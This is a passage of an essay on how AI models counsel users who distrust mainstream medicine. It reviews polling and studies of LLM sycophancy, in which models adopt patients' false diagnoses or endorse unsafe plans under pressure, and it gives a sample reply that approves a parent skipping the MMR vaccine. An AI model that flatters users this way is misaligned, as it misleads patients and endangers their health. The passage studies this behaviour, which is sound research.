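# How an AI assistant should counsel users who distrust mainstream medicine

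## Distrust of medicine and the two ways an assistant can fail

Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot about their health, and some of these people distrust doctors, health agencies or drug companies. Counselling such a user means helping them make a sound decision about their health without deceiving them or taking the decision away from them. Doctors and public-health researchers have worked on the same problem for years, mostly in conversations with parents about childhood vaccines. Research on how language models handle these conversations is much newer, so much of the advice for assistants has to come from that earlier work.

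Suppose a parent writes to an assistant: "The health agencies lied about Covid, and I've read that MMR causes autism, so my daughter isn't getting it." MMR, the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, does not cause autism. The claim goes back to a 1990s study that the journal later retracted. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research and polling organisation, found in May that 66% of American adults had heard the claim and that 36% of parents thought it probably or definitely true.

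An assistant can fail this parent by agreeing. It might write: "You're right not to trust them. The agencies misled everyone about Covid, and you know your daughter better than any official does. Plenty of parents are skipping MMR now, and it's a perfectly reasonable choice." The parent will probably like this answer, and the girl stays unprotected against measles. The assistant never says that MMR causes autism, but the parent will reasonably take the reply as confirmation, because the assistant didn't challenge the claim and approved the decision based on it. The words "you're right" also give the parent a second opinion, which the assistant has no grounds for because the parent hasn't said which agency lied, or about what.

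It can also fail by lecturing: "That is misinformation. The journal retracted that study years ago, and health agencies all over the world have confirmed that the vaccine is safe. By refusing it you are putting your daughter and other children in danger. Please book an appointment as soon as possible." The facts are right, which makes the failure easier to miss. The assistant cites health agencies as proof to a parent who began by saying that health agencies lie. It ignores Covid, the parent's stated reason for doubting everything else. It asks no questions, so it doesn't find out how old the girl is, whether she has had a first dose, or what the parent read. Experiments can settle whether scolding like this makes people believe the false claim more strongly. Even if it doesn't, the parent may end the conversation, and the girl would then be no better protected than after the flattering reply.

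Both replies probably misjudge how sure the parent is. The words "I've read that" may accurately reflect the parent's uncertainty. Fewer than one in ten adults in the KFF poll called any of four common vaccine myths definitely true, and at least half answered "probably true" or "probably false" to each. Parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended vaccine were more likely than others to believe or lean towards believing the autism claim (57% compared with 30%). But 45% of these parents gave a mixture of true and false answers across the four myths and answered "probably" to at least two.

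### Terms, and the line between a feeling and a claim

*Medical mistrust* is the belief that doctors, health agencies or drug companies may be incompetent, dishonest or hostile to one's interests. *Vaccine hesitancy* is reluctance or delay in accepting an available vaccine. *Pediatric Vaccine Hesitancy in the United States* (Kaushik, Fomicheva and colleagues, 2025) uses the World Health Organization's definition, which covers both delay and outright refusal. Delay is more common than refusal in the United States.

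Vaccine hesitancy and distrust of medicine do not always occur together. The usual list of causes of hesitancy, as Kaushik and colleagues describe it, is low confidence in the vaccine, complacency about the disease and difficulty getting the shot. Only the first has much to do with trust. A parent who thinks measles died out long ago, or who cannot get to a clinic on a weekday, may hesitate while trusting doctors completely. Many people who think badly of drug companies still vaccinate their children on schedule.

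*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate, and it comes largely from how developers train models. In a preliminary report that KFF summarised in mid-2026, a United Nations scientific panel warned that highly agreeable AI systems can validate a user's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are accurate. *Mirroring* is repeating a user's distrust back as if it were the assistant's own judgement. An assistant can do this without making a medical error. For example, it could open with "I don't trust those agencies either" and then correctly tell the parent that MMR does not cause autism.

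Mirroring endorses a user's claim, whereas ordinary kindness only requires understanding the user's feeling. The assistant can say "It sounds as though Covid left you feeling that people you relied on had misled you" because this is true if the parent does feel that way, whatever the agencies did. It needs evidence about the agencies to say "The agencies misled you." One rough check is whether the sentence would still be true if the agencies had been honest throughout. If it would, the assistant can say it on the parent's word alone.

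This does not require the assistant to defend every official. If the parent cites a statement that an agency made in 2021 and later withdrew, the assistant can check the record and agree that the agency was wrong. Agreeing is not sycophantic here, because it is accurate. The assistant goes wrong if it treats that one error as grounds for judging the agency as a whole, or the MMR vaccine.

### Who distrusts whom

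"Distrust of medicine" can mean distrust of at least three things: an institution such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a product such as a vaccine, or a particular clinician. Americans currently trust them to very different degrees.

Public opinion of the institutions has fallen sharply. In a September 2026 Gallup poll, 26% of adults rated the CDC's performance excellent or good, down from 64% in 2019, and 44% rated it poor (Adkins, 2026, *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*). For the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and vaccines, the share rating it excellent or good was 25%. *One Year In* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, 2026) reported that 50% of 2,205 adults polled that spring trusted the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% a year earlier. KFF found that 51% had at least a fair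 amount of trust in the CDC for reliable health information, and the same share trusted the FDA that much.

The 26% and 51% results need not conflict, because a person can think an agency performs badly and still believe its figures on measles. The party breakdowns are harder to reconcile.

| Poll (all 2026) | What respondents judged | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
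| Gallup, reported by Adkins | CDC's performance is excellent or good | 26% | 20% | 32% |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation | Trust in CDC's health recommendations | 50% | 34% | 67% |
| KFF | Trust in CDC for reliable health information | 51% | 58% | 49% |

Republicans view the CDC more favorably than Democrats do in the first two polls, and slightly less favorably in the third. An earlier KFF poll, published in February and limited to vaccine information, also found more trust in the agency among Democrats (55%) than Republicans (43%). Wording may explain part of the disagreement between the polls, since a Democrat who rejects what the CDC's new leaders recommend might still consider most of its published information reliable. But 34% and 58% are far apart, and it would be a mistake to rely heavily on either figure.

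The pollsters agree that Democratic trust has dropped steeply since President Trump returned to office and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary. In 2021, when Gallup's positive rating among Republicans had fallen to 16%, a user who said "I don't trust the CDC" was quite likely to have a grievance about Covid policy. In 2026 the same words may come from someone who thinks the agency has turned against vaccines, and who needs a very different answer. Trust has fallen across demographic groups. Polling by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation found that within a year it fell from 80% to 48% among women, from 77% to 43% among Black adults and from 81% to 50% among Hispanic adults. Trust in state and local health departments fell less, and 66% and 70% of adults, respectively, still trust them.

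Confidence in medical products can differ from confidence in the agencies that recommend them. In October 2026, KFF reported that supporters of both parties had high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines, at a time when barely half the public trusted the CDC. About half of parents in the same poll wrongly believed that spacing vaccines out is healthier for children. Parents also trust some vaccines more than others. In KFF's figures from summer 2025, large majorities were confident that MMR is safe, but fewer than half were confident that Covid vaccines are safe for children. Kaushik and colleagues note that studies have not consistently found that the political fight over Covid vaccines led more parents to refuse MMR. The parent in the example has carried distrust over from Covid to MMR, but an assistant should not assume that every user angry about Covid has done the same.

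Clinicians have kept most of the public's trust. KFF found that 86% of adults have at least a fair amount of trust in their own doctor, including large majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that people's confidence in their own providers stayed high while confidence in the CDC, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health fell during 2025, based on a survey the Annenberg Public Policy Center has run since 2021. Parents trust paediatricians more than any other source on vaccines. KFF found that even among parents who support Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement, more trust their child's paediatrician than trust Kennedy.

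This does not hold for a minority. In the KFF poll on vaccine myths, 16% of adults had no provider they trusted to answer their questions, and 46% of that group leaned towards believing that Covid vaccines had killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of everyone else. Some of the group distrust doctors and others have no doctor; over a third have no insurance. The parent who wrote about MMR mentioned the agencies and one vaccine, but not the girl's own doctor. On these numbers there is a fair chance that the parent trusts that doctor, but neither bad reply leaves any room to find out.

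### How many people ask a chatbot about health

In an early 2026 KFF poll, 32% of US adults said they had used an AI tool for physical or mental health advice in the past year. A later KFF poll found that 29% were doing so at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024. In a late 2025 West Health–Gallup poll reported by the Associated Press (2026), roughly a quarter of adults had done so in the previous 30 days. Worldwide, more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to a January 2026 count by its developer, OpenAI, cited in Columbia University's *Paging 'Dr. ChatGPT'*.

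Most of these users do not seem to turn to an assistant because they distrust medicine. Among the users KFF polled, 65% said a major reason was that they wanted a quick answer, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable asking in private. About a fifth could not afford a provider, and nearly as many had no regular one or could not get an appointment.

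*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Health* by a team at Microsoft, is the largest study of what people ask. The team took over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot from January 2026 and used language models to write a short anonymous summary of each and sort the summaries into twelve categories. General health information made up over 40%. Nearly one in five conversations concerned the symptoms, test results or conditions of the user or somebody close to them. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suspect that the general category hides many personal questions. In the MMR case, for example, a worried parent who types only "does MMR cause autism?" would seem to want general information.

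None of the twelve categories records whether the user distrusts medicine, so the study cannot be used to estimate how many people resemble this parent. The closest evidence is the KFF poll on myths, in which 35% of adults who ask an AI about health at least weekly thought the autism claim was probably or definitely true, compared with 20% of those who never do. The difference remained after controlling for age, race, education and party. Chatbots may be confirming the belief, or people who already doubt official advice may be turning to chatbots, and a single survey cannot show which.

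### How an assistant's position differs from a doctor's

A paediatrician who hears the parent's sentence can examine the girl, open her vaccination record and, if the parent agrees, give the injection before they leave. An assistant has only what the parent types. That limits it more when the user is asking about someone else, as in one in seven of the symptom and condition questions that Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied. They point out that users asking about a dependent may give less accurate or complete information.

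The doctor also knows the family and will usually see them again, so if today's conversation goes badly, they can return to the subject at the next check-up in six months. An assistant often starts with no history, though this is changing as users share their records. Of those who had asked an AI about health, 41% told KFF that they had uploaded personal medical information. The parent can also leave a chat more easily than a consulting room. They can close it at the first line that sounds like a lecture and open another assistant that may be more obliging.

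Some of the differences help the assistant. It has no waiting room or ten-minute limit, and a parent may admit to it in private what they would not tell a doctor. It is also available at night, when most clinics are closed and, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues found, personal questions about symptoms and emotional health increase.

How much weight users give the answers is less certain. In a small online survey by Yun and Bickmore (2025), 63 of 297 people had used chatbots for health information; 30 of the 63 had followed the advice and only 12 had cross-checked it. KFF's national sample is better evidence of what users do afterwards. Of adults who had asked an AI about their physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The other four in ten did not, so no clinician had the chance to correct a bad answer.

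## Whether agreeing with a user's distrust harms their health

The parent in the example had decided against the MMR vaccine before opening the chat, so an assistant's agreement harms the girl only if a different answer would have led the parent to vaccinate her, or to do it sooner. Agreeing with users' distrust harms health only if four conditions hold: assistants give in to users' false beliefs, their agreement changes what users believe or keeps them from changing their minds, the belief affects the care users seek or accept, and the difference in care makes somebody's health worse.

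Each added link in the chain makes harm less likely. If each of the four links held half the time (an invented figure), one false belief in sixteen would end in harm. Even a far smaller share would be a lot of people, because so many ask assistants about health. Strong evidence for one link cannot make up for weak evidence for another, and the evidence about AI is much better for the start of the chain than for the end.

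### How often assistants give in

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine language models in mock consultations. They took 1,391 cases from a set of US medical licensing questions and a harder set of case reports, and rewrote each as a patient's own account. The tested model read the account and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then argued for a particular belief over three more turns. The patient never added a symptom or a test result, so there was no clinical reason for the tested model to move towards that belief.

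The team varied how wrong the patient's belief was. At the hardest level, the patient named a condition close to the right answer. At the easier levels, the patient named a real but unrelated disease, blamed an unrelated organ, or claimed to have an invented illness such as "Avernex syndrome". The team also varied how the patient argued. One patient was anxious and quoted health forums, one was frightened of the real diagnosis, one reported what other AI systems had concluded, and one claimed to have a rare disease and said doctors had dismissed them for years.

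By the end, the models had made the patient's false belief their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, excluding those where the patient blamed an organ instead of naming a diagnosis. The figure was 32.1% when the belief was close to the truth. In another 19.5% of conversations overall, the models replaced their first diagnosis with one that nobody had proposed.

The models adopted the belief of the patient with a history of dismissal in 43.0% of conversations, against 12.6% to 21.9% for the other three patients. This patient is the closest in the experiment to a user who distrusts medicine, so the result suggests that such users may get more false agreement than most. But the same patient also claimed months of research, objected to relying on common diagnoses and cited outside support, and any of these could have raised the rate. A history of dismissal can also be weak evidence that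 the obvious diagnosis is wrong. A good doctor who hears that several colleagues settled on that diagnosis without helping the patient might reasonably think again, though that would not justify agreeing that the patient has an invented disease.

Two more patients served as controls. One accepted the diagnosis and asked practical questions, while the other kept expressing doubt without naming an alternative. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each model had changed its leading diagnosis after three turns, whether to the one the patient believed or to any other.

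| Model tested by Manoranjan and colleagues | Patient accepts the diagnosis | Patient voices vague doubt | Patient insists on a similar but wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.8 | 48.4 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.5 | 42.9 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6 | 48.2 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.2 | 63.3 | 41.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 4.7 | 40.5 | 48.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 76.4 | 59.5 |
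| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.5 | 78.6 | 65.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.2 | 91.5 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

Both kinds of objection are *pushback*, which means objecting to an answer without adding new evidence. For every model except MedGemma-27B, vague doubt did more damage than a named wrong diagnosis. Perhaps a model can check a named disease against the symptoms and reject it, but has nothing to check when told "that doesn't feel right." Even when the models had rated their confidence in a diagnosis five out of five, they gave it up under vague doubt in 26.7% to 93.5% of conversations.

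The results for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna matter most for ordinary users, because these were the free versions of two widely used assistants at the time of the tests. They adopted a false belief close to the truth in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, respectively. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations, compared with 50.0% for Gemma-3-27B. Both models' rates are well below the average, which several small or older models raise. Three turns of pressure towards a similar diagnosis still lowered each model's accuracy on the licensing questions by about 12 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 ended with roughly 49% of its leading diagnoses correct, down from 60%.

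An assistant that never changed its answer would also be a problem, because patients are sometimes right. When the patient named the correct diagnosis, the models switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 6.7% to 51.9% of conversations, depending on the model. Most models switched to the patient's belief more often when it was correct than when it was false. For Gemma-3-27B, this gap was only 1.4 percentage points when the false belief was close to the truth, so the model barely distinguished between a patient who was right and one who was nearly right.

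These patients were simulations, and they described their illnesses in clinical detail that few real users could supply. They demanded that the models accept a diagnosis, and none of them said that health agencies lie. The team also switched off the models' reasoning, the working that many models write out before they answer, and it is hard to guess which way this biased the results. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) compared four models with and without extended reasoning, and found that reasoning delayed unsafe agreement in three of them and hastened it in the fourth.

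Joy and Farhan's own test is closer to the parent's situation because its users want approval for something they intend to do. In each of 600 scripted conversations, a user asks for unsuitable medication, plans to manage a condition unsafely at home, or resists getting care for worrying symptoms. The user states the unsafe belief and then presses it four times, citing personal experience, then friends and family, then an article or video, and finally demanding agreement. Joy and Farhan ran 20 model configurations through every conversation under four sets of instructions and had another language model grade the resulting 240,000 answers.

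Only 5.9% of the models' first answers agreed with the unsafe belief, but 58.5% did after the user cited personal experience. The figure dropped to 39.0% when the user cited friends and family, though almost half of the answers at that point were too vague to count as agreement or disagreement. Agreement rose to 73.4% when the user cited outside material and 75.7% at the final demand. The models agreed with the unsafe belief at least once in 86.8% of conversations. The most resistant model, GPT-5.4-Mini, agreed in 21.9% of its answers and at least once in half of its conversations. Telling the models not to be sycophantic lowered the overall rate of agreement from 58.0% to 43.9%.

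These rates are so high partly because the grading was strict. An answer that warned the user, recommended a doctor and then gave conditional permission to go ahead counted as unsafe agreement. That seems right for this purpose, because a parent who reads "do talk to your paediatrician, but waiting a few years is a reasonable choice" will probably remember the second half. The scripts are more of a weakness, because the simulated user pushes further after every answer, even one that would have satisfied a real person.

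Another large test found much lower rates. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 500 consumer health questions, each paired with a plausible, physician-checked false claim. Across 1.2 million trials, the models endorsed the claim 2.53% of the time when it came with the question and 6.99% of the time when the user raised it to challenge a correct answer. After a challenge, the models agreed more often with users who presented themselves as physicians (9.01%) than with laypeople (5.05%).

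Two models appear in both studies, which helps to explain the gap. Qwen2.5-72B gave in to 9.45% of the challenges in Ping and colleagues' study, but 65.4% of its answers in Joy and Farhan's test were unsafe agreement. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.41% and 34.9%. The test therefore seems to matter far more than the model. Ping and colleagues challenged each answer once, while Joy and Farhan's user pressed four times. Ping and colleagues' questions also had textbook answers, such as the symptoms of a disease, and a model may be more likely to stick to a fact than to keep refusing someone permission. The 0.41% figure is slightly suspect because GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers in that study, including its own, though human raters agreed closely with its grades on a sample.

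Models also gave in more often on questions about how common a condition is or who is at risk (16.6%) than on questions in any other category (at most 5.5%). Fake sources made agreement more likely when they appeared in the opening message, but less likely when they were used to challenge an answer already given, apparently because the models then devoted more of their reasoning to examining the source. The parent's "I've read that MMR causes autism" comes in the opening message, where the models had to answer the question and judge the source at the same time.

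Ping and colleagues also read the written reasoning of two of the models. When a challenged model spent little of its reasoning revisiting its earlier answer, it gave in less than 2% of the time. When it spent more than 40% of its reasoning this way, it gave in about 77% of the time. The researchers caution that the written reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer. A model may also revisit its earlier answer because it is already about to drop it.

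All three studies test whether a model accepts a false medical belief. The flattering reply in the example doesn't accept one, because it approves of the parent's decision without mentioning autism. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of approval in 11 leading models, using everyday requests for advice, accounts of interpersonal conflicts and statements about harmful acts. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts where online readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

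There is strong evidence that assistants give in to users. Different teams have found it with different methods, and training a model for warmth can make it worse. Nobody knows how often it happens to real users, and estimates run from under 1% to three-quarters of answers. The consumer assistants in these tests do better than most of the other models, but no one has directly measured how these assistants respond to a user who complains that health agencies are dishonest.

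### Whether agreement changes what users believe

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which online readers had sided against them, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the critical one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable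 one.

Participants also rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to come back to it. Many called it objective or fair when it had only repeated their own view. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust the reply less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

These findings should be applied to the parent with caution. The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they cannot show how much the agreeable chatbot increased people's certainty and how much the critical one reduced it. If the parent has already made up their mind, agreement may not make them much more certain, and would then do harm mostly by missing a chance to change their mind. The team left out a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. If the parent does the same, "it's your decision"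 will not be a safe middle course.

The other reason is that the participants were talking about quarrels. Whether somebody treated a friend badly is partly a matter of opinion, and the user is the only witness the chatbot hears from, whereas the parent can look up whether MMR causes autism. Being able to check ought to make a user's beliefs about health harder to shift by agreement alone, but only if the user accepts some source that could correct the chatbot, and the parent has already ruled out the health agencies.

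In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning could protect users from a chatbot that always took their side. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with it. Above the chat, people saw no label, a notice that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with a sentence about the harm this can do. The notice had no measurable effect. Both warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's integrity by a little under 0.2 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), but neither reliably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

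That paper's title slightly overstates its findings. The team decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about. Three of the four estimates of influence for the two warnings have confidence intervals that extend past 0.15, so a small benefit remains possible, but a large one does not. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects how people judge the chatbot, while the influence may come from feeling understood and cared for, which the warnings didn't change. Some users who distrust medicine will also distrust AI companies, but being wary of the assistant may do little to protect them from its influence.

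*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Discussing personal topics with an agreeable chatbot narrowed the gap between people's willingness to take advice from the chatbot and from friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with a neutral chatbot. Feeling understood explained more than half of the shift, while increased certainty did not explain it. If health advice works the same way, repeated agreement might harm users by leading them to rely on the assistant instead of people who would have objected, such as a spouse or the girl's doctor.

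There is little direct evidence about medical advice. In a Pennsylvania State University study described in MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026), people consulted a "Dr. Alex" and then saw whether a chatbot agreed with the doctor. Agreement raised their confidence in the doctor's recommendation, while disagreement made the medicine seem more uncertain and the doctor lazier. Both effects appeared only when Dr. Alex seemed human-like. The article describes Dr. Alex as AI-powered, so the result may not apply to a doctor whom a family has known for years. It does suggest that an assistant can weaken a user's trust in a clinician merely by disagreeing, without attacking the clinician.

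There is good experimental evidence that agreeing with people makes them surer of themselves in personal disputes. The evidence is indirect for beliefs about health, and nobody seems to have tested the effect on people who already distrust doctors or vaccines.

### Whether the belief changes the care people get

Vaccine researchers distinguish *intention*, what people say they will do, from *uptake*, what they then do. Most of the outcomes in these experiments are intentions. A participant who says they would not apologise may later do so, and a parent who leaves a chat feeling vindicated may still have their child vaccinated to meet the school's deadline.

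Most evidence about behaviour comes from people's own reports. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, describes a 2025 experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people said they had followed a chatbot's advice, including health advice, after a 20-minute conversation. This experiment and a small survey by Yun and Bickmore suggest that people act on what assistants tell them. They don't show whether people would have done the same thing anyway, which is the main difficulty when the assistant is agreeing with a plan the user already had.

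The best-documented case of someone refusing treatment based on an AI's answers is Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle. The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article, and *The role of AI in the death of my father*, an essay by his son Ben, describe the case in detail. In 2024, doctors diagnosed Riley with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer that often grows slowly. That August, his oncologist, Eddie Marzbani, told him it was time to start treatment. Riley liked Marzbani, but decades of unexplained illness had made him sceptical of medicine, and he asked for time to think.

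Riley came back convinced that his leukaemia had turned into a rare and aggressive form called Richter's transformation, and that the treatment would make it worse. Marzbani could find no sign of this in his blood tests or scans. Riley had been questioning several AI tools, and he sent his oncologist a report from one of them, the search engine Perplexity, to justify his refusal. He was a careful user by most standards, who knew that such tools make mistakes and often read the papers they cited.

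His son Ben, who writes a newsletter about the limits of AI, found out by reading his father's medical records. In a phone call in July 2025, Ben asked Riley to let Marzbani speak to the family. Riley refused. Ben shouted at him for staking his life on a report that might be full of invented facts, and hung up. According to The Star, the call only made Riley more determined. He texted Ben that the evidence was clear and attached one of the papers the report cited.

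Ben then wrote to two specialists whose research appeared in the report. One of them, David Bond, found that the report cited barely relevant studies, gave percentages that seemed to be made up, and described his own work in a way he could not recognise. Both specialists urged Riley to follow his oncologist's advice. Ben passed this on, but it did not change Riley's mind either. Riley started treatment only when his health was failing, stopped after a few infusions because he was too frail, and died a week before Christmas.

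Riley held out during the phone call, but he also held out when his son came back with a calm case supported by three doctors. The call therefore doesn't prove that scolding makes people more stubborn. The shouting may have made things worse, or Riley may have been unwilling to change his mind that summer however anyone spoke to him.

The case is also weaker evidence about agreement than it first appears. Manoranjan and colleagues open their paper with it as an example of sycophancy, in which an AI reinforced what a patient already believed. But Ben Riley writes in his essay that his father believed he had Richter's transformation because Perplexity told him so. If the idea came from the AI, the failure was an ordinary factual error. It would count as sycophancy only if his father had already suspected the condition and the tool had agreed. Neither account includes the questions his father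 typed, so it is hard to tell which happened.

Riley's son writes that he does not think AI killed his father, and that without it his father, who feared hospitals, might well have found other research to justify avoiding them. That seems a fair reading, but Riley did not refuse all medicine. He accepted radiation for lung cancer in the same period. The leukaemia treatment was the one he had a detailed, official-looking reason to refuse. The AI seems to have given him an argument that he found hard to abandon, even if it may not have created his reluctance.

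A single case can show that the sequence is possible, but not how often it happens. There is also no comparison with what would have happened if Riley had asked the same questions and gotten better answers. This link has the weakest evidence of the four.

### Whether the missed care makes people sicker

Going without effective treatment has the same consequences whether or not an AI influenced the decision, and researchers have studied those consequences for a long time. Distrust kept people from care well before chatbots existed. The harm depends mostly on what care a person refuses.

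Forgoing standard treatment for a serious cancer can do great harm. *Use of Alternative Medicine for Cancer and Its Impact on Survival* (Johnson, Park and colleagues, 2018) examined 281 people in a national US cancer registry who had chosen alternative medicine in place of standard treatment for breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer that had not spread to distant parts of the body. It compared them with 560 similar patients who had received standard treatment. After five years, about 55% of the alternative-medicine group were alive, against 78% of the others, and their risk of death was two and a half times as high. The study found no clear difference for prostate cancer, which often grows slowly.

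These patients chose their own treatment, so something other than the treatment may explain part of the gap. The team matched the groups on age, stage of cancer, other illnesses and insurance, among other things, but a registry does not record everything that affects survival, such as frailty or support at home. The people who refused standard treatment tended to be better off and to have fewer other illnesses, which should have favoured them. Any who later changed their minds and had standard treatment would also have made the gap look smaller. Confounding seems unlikely to account for a difference this large, though the exact figure is less certain than its direction.

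None of those patients had leukaemia, so we cannot use the study to estimate how much time Joe Riley lost. He also had lung cancer and kidney disease, and his death certificate lists leukaemia as only one of the causes. Marzbani had warned in his notes that it might become too late to treat the leukaemia, and by the time Riley agreed to treatment, he was too weak to continue it. The delay probably harmed him, but it is impossible to say how much.

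For the girl in the example, the medical facts are clearer and the risk is smaller. Two doses of MMR prevent about 97% of measles cases among people exposed to the virus. Without the vaccine, she will probably catch measles if there is a local outbreak, but she will come to no harm if she is never exposed. Her risk therefore depends heavily on where the family lives and whether other parents there vaccinate their children. If an assistant agrees with many distrustful parents in one town, it also makes an outbreak more likely for every family there, including those with babies too young for the vaccine.

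### Why nobody has followed the whole chain

No published study appears to have tracked whether people's health changed after an assistant agreed with their distrust of medicine. Manoranjan and colleagues studied simulated patients, so they could not measure effects on real people's health. Cheng and colleagues ran experiments with real people, but the participants were discussing quarrels. The cancer patients made their choices before chatbots existed.

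No ethics committee should approve a trial that randomly assigns distrustful patients to an assistant that agrees with them and then tracks who falls ill, though that would be the most direct test. Researchers could instead compare an ordinary assistant with one that is better at holding its position, among parents who have put off MMR, and check vaccination records some months later. Those records would be enough to test the links that are in doubt, because the vaccine's benefit is already well established. Detecting a difference in measles cases would take an enormous trial.

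Developers have to decide how their assistants answer before anyone runs such a trial, and the uncertainty gives them little reason to let an assistant agree. The only benefits of agreement observed in these experiments are that users like it and come back. Coming back might help if a later conversation changed the parent's mind, but an assistant that had already approved of skipping the vaccine would first have to contradict itself.

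## Working out what the user distrusts and how urgent the matter is

An assistant first has to work out which parts of a message are true, so that it neither flatters nor lectures the user. The parent's sentence about MMR mixes a complaint, a medical claim and a choice, and only the medical claim is plainly false.

The assistant can sort a message like this into five parts before answering. An *experience* is something that happened to the user. A *true criticism* is a well-founded complaint about doctors, agencies or companies. A *false claim* is a statement that the evidence contradicts. A *value* is what the user cares about. A *decision* is what they have done or plan to do.

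The parent's case is fairly easy because nothing terrible is likely to happen this week. Suppose instead that the user is a woman who is right about more than the parent is, but is also in more danger. She writes: "For two years doctors told me my pain was stress, and it turned out to be endometriosis. Last month they found a clot in my leg and put me on a blood thinner. They only push pills for the money, so I stopped taking it on Sunday."

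| Part of the message | Parent refusing MMR | Woman who stopped her blood thinner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experience | Has read that MMR causes autism; describes no particular event during Covid | Doctors blamed her pain on stress for two years |
| True criticism | Possibly, depending on what "lied" refers to | Her doctors missed a disease she had |
| False claim | MMR causes autism | Doctors prescribe only for the money |
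| Value | Unstated, probably the girl's safety | Unstated, probably that doctors believe her about her own body |
| Decision | Not to vaccinate, for now | Has already stopped the medicine |

The assistant can't tell much from the parent's message. "Lied about Covid" is a false claim if the parent means that officials invented the pandemic, but it could also be a fair criticism. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Soon after Covid vaccines arrived, Anthony Fauci, then chief medical adviser to the US president, suggested that the country would reach herd immunity once 60–70% of people were vaccinated. He raised the figure in steps to 85%, and explained that his earlier numbers were not exactly what he believed, because he had adjusted them to what he felt the public would accept. A parent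 who has this in mind has a real grievance, though it has no bearing on measles.

The parent also gives two reasons for the decision but may be relying on only one of them. The assistant could ask, "If you were sure MMR didn't cause autism, would anything else about it still worry you?" If the answer is yes, correcting the autism claim won't be enough to get the girl vaccinated.

With the woman, an assistant that notices only the false part will start defending drug companies while her clot goes untreated.

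No trial has tested this division into five parts. The reason for using it is that the parts need different treatment. For example, the assistant needs to check a criticism in a way that it doesn't need to check an experience, and it should respect a value even when the medical claim beside it is wrong. The assistant should leave the sorting out of its reply, where it would read as grading the user.

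### What mistrust questionnaires measure

Researchers who study medical mistrust have had to make some of the same distinctions. One of their main tools is the Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale, a set of 12 statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Its three subscales cover suspicion, experiences of discrimination and lack of support (Knopf, Krombach and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring research mistrust in adolescents and adults*). One statement is that people of the respondent's ethnic group should be suspicious of what doctors tell them. Another, which counts towards trust, is that doctors have the group's best interests in mind.

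The same total score can reflect very different complaints. *Black parents' views and understanding of prenatal genetic testing*, a UK survey, reports an average score of 38.2. Of the about 110 parents who answered, 76.4% agreed that health professionals don't take the medical complaints of their ethnic group seriously, and 44.5% said that staff had treated them unfairly because of their ethnicity. A parent could score high because of a bad experience in one hospital or because they distrust everything doctors say, and an assistant would need to answer these differently.

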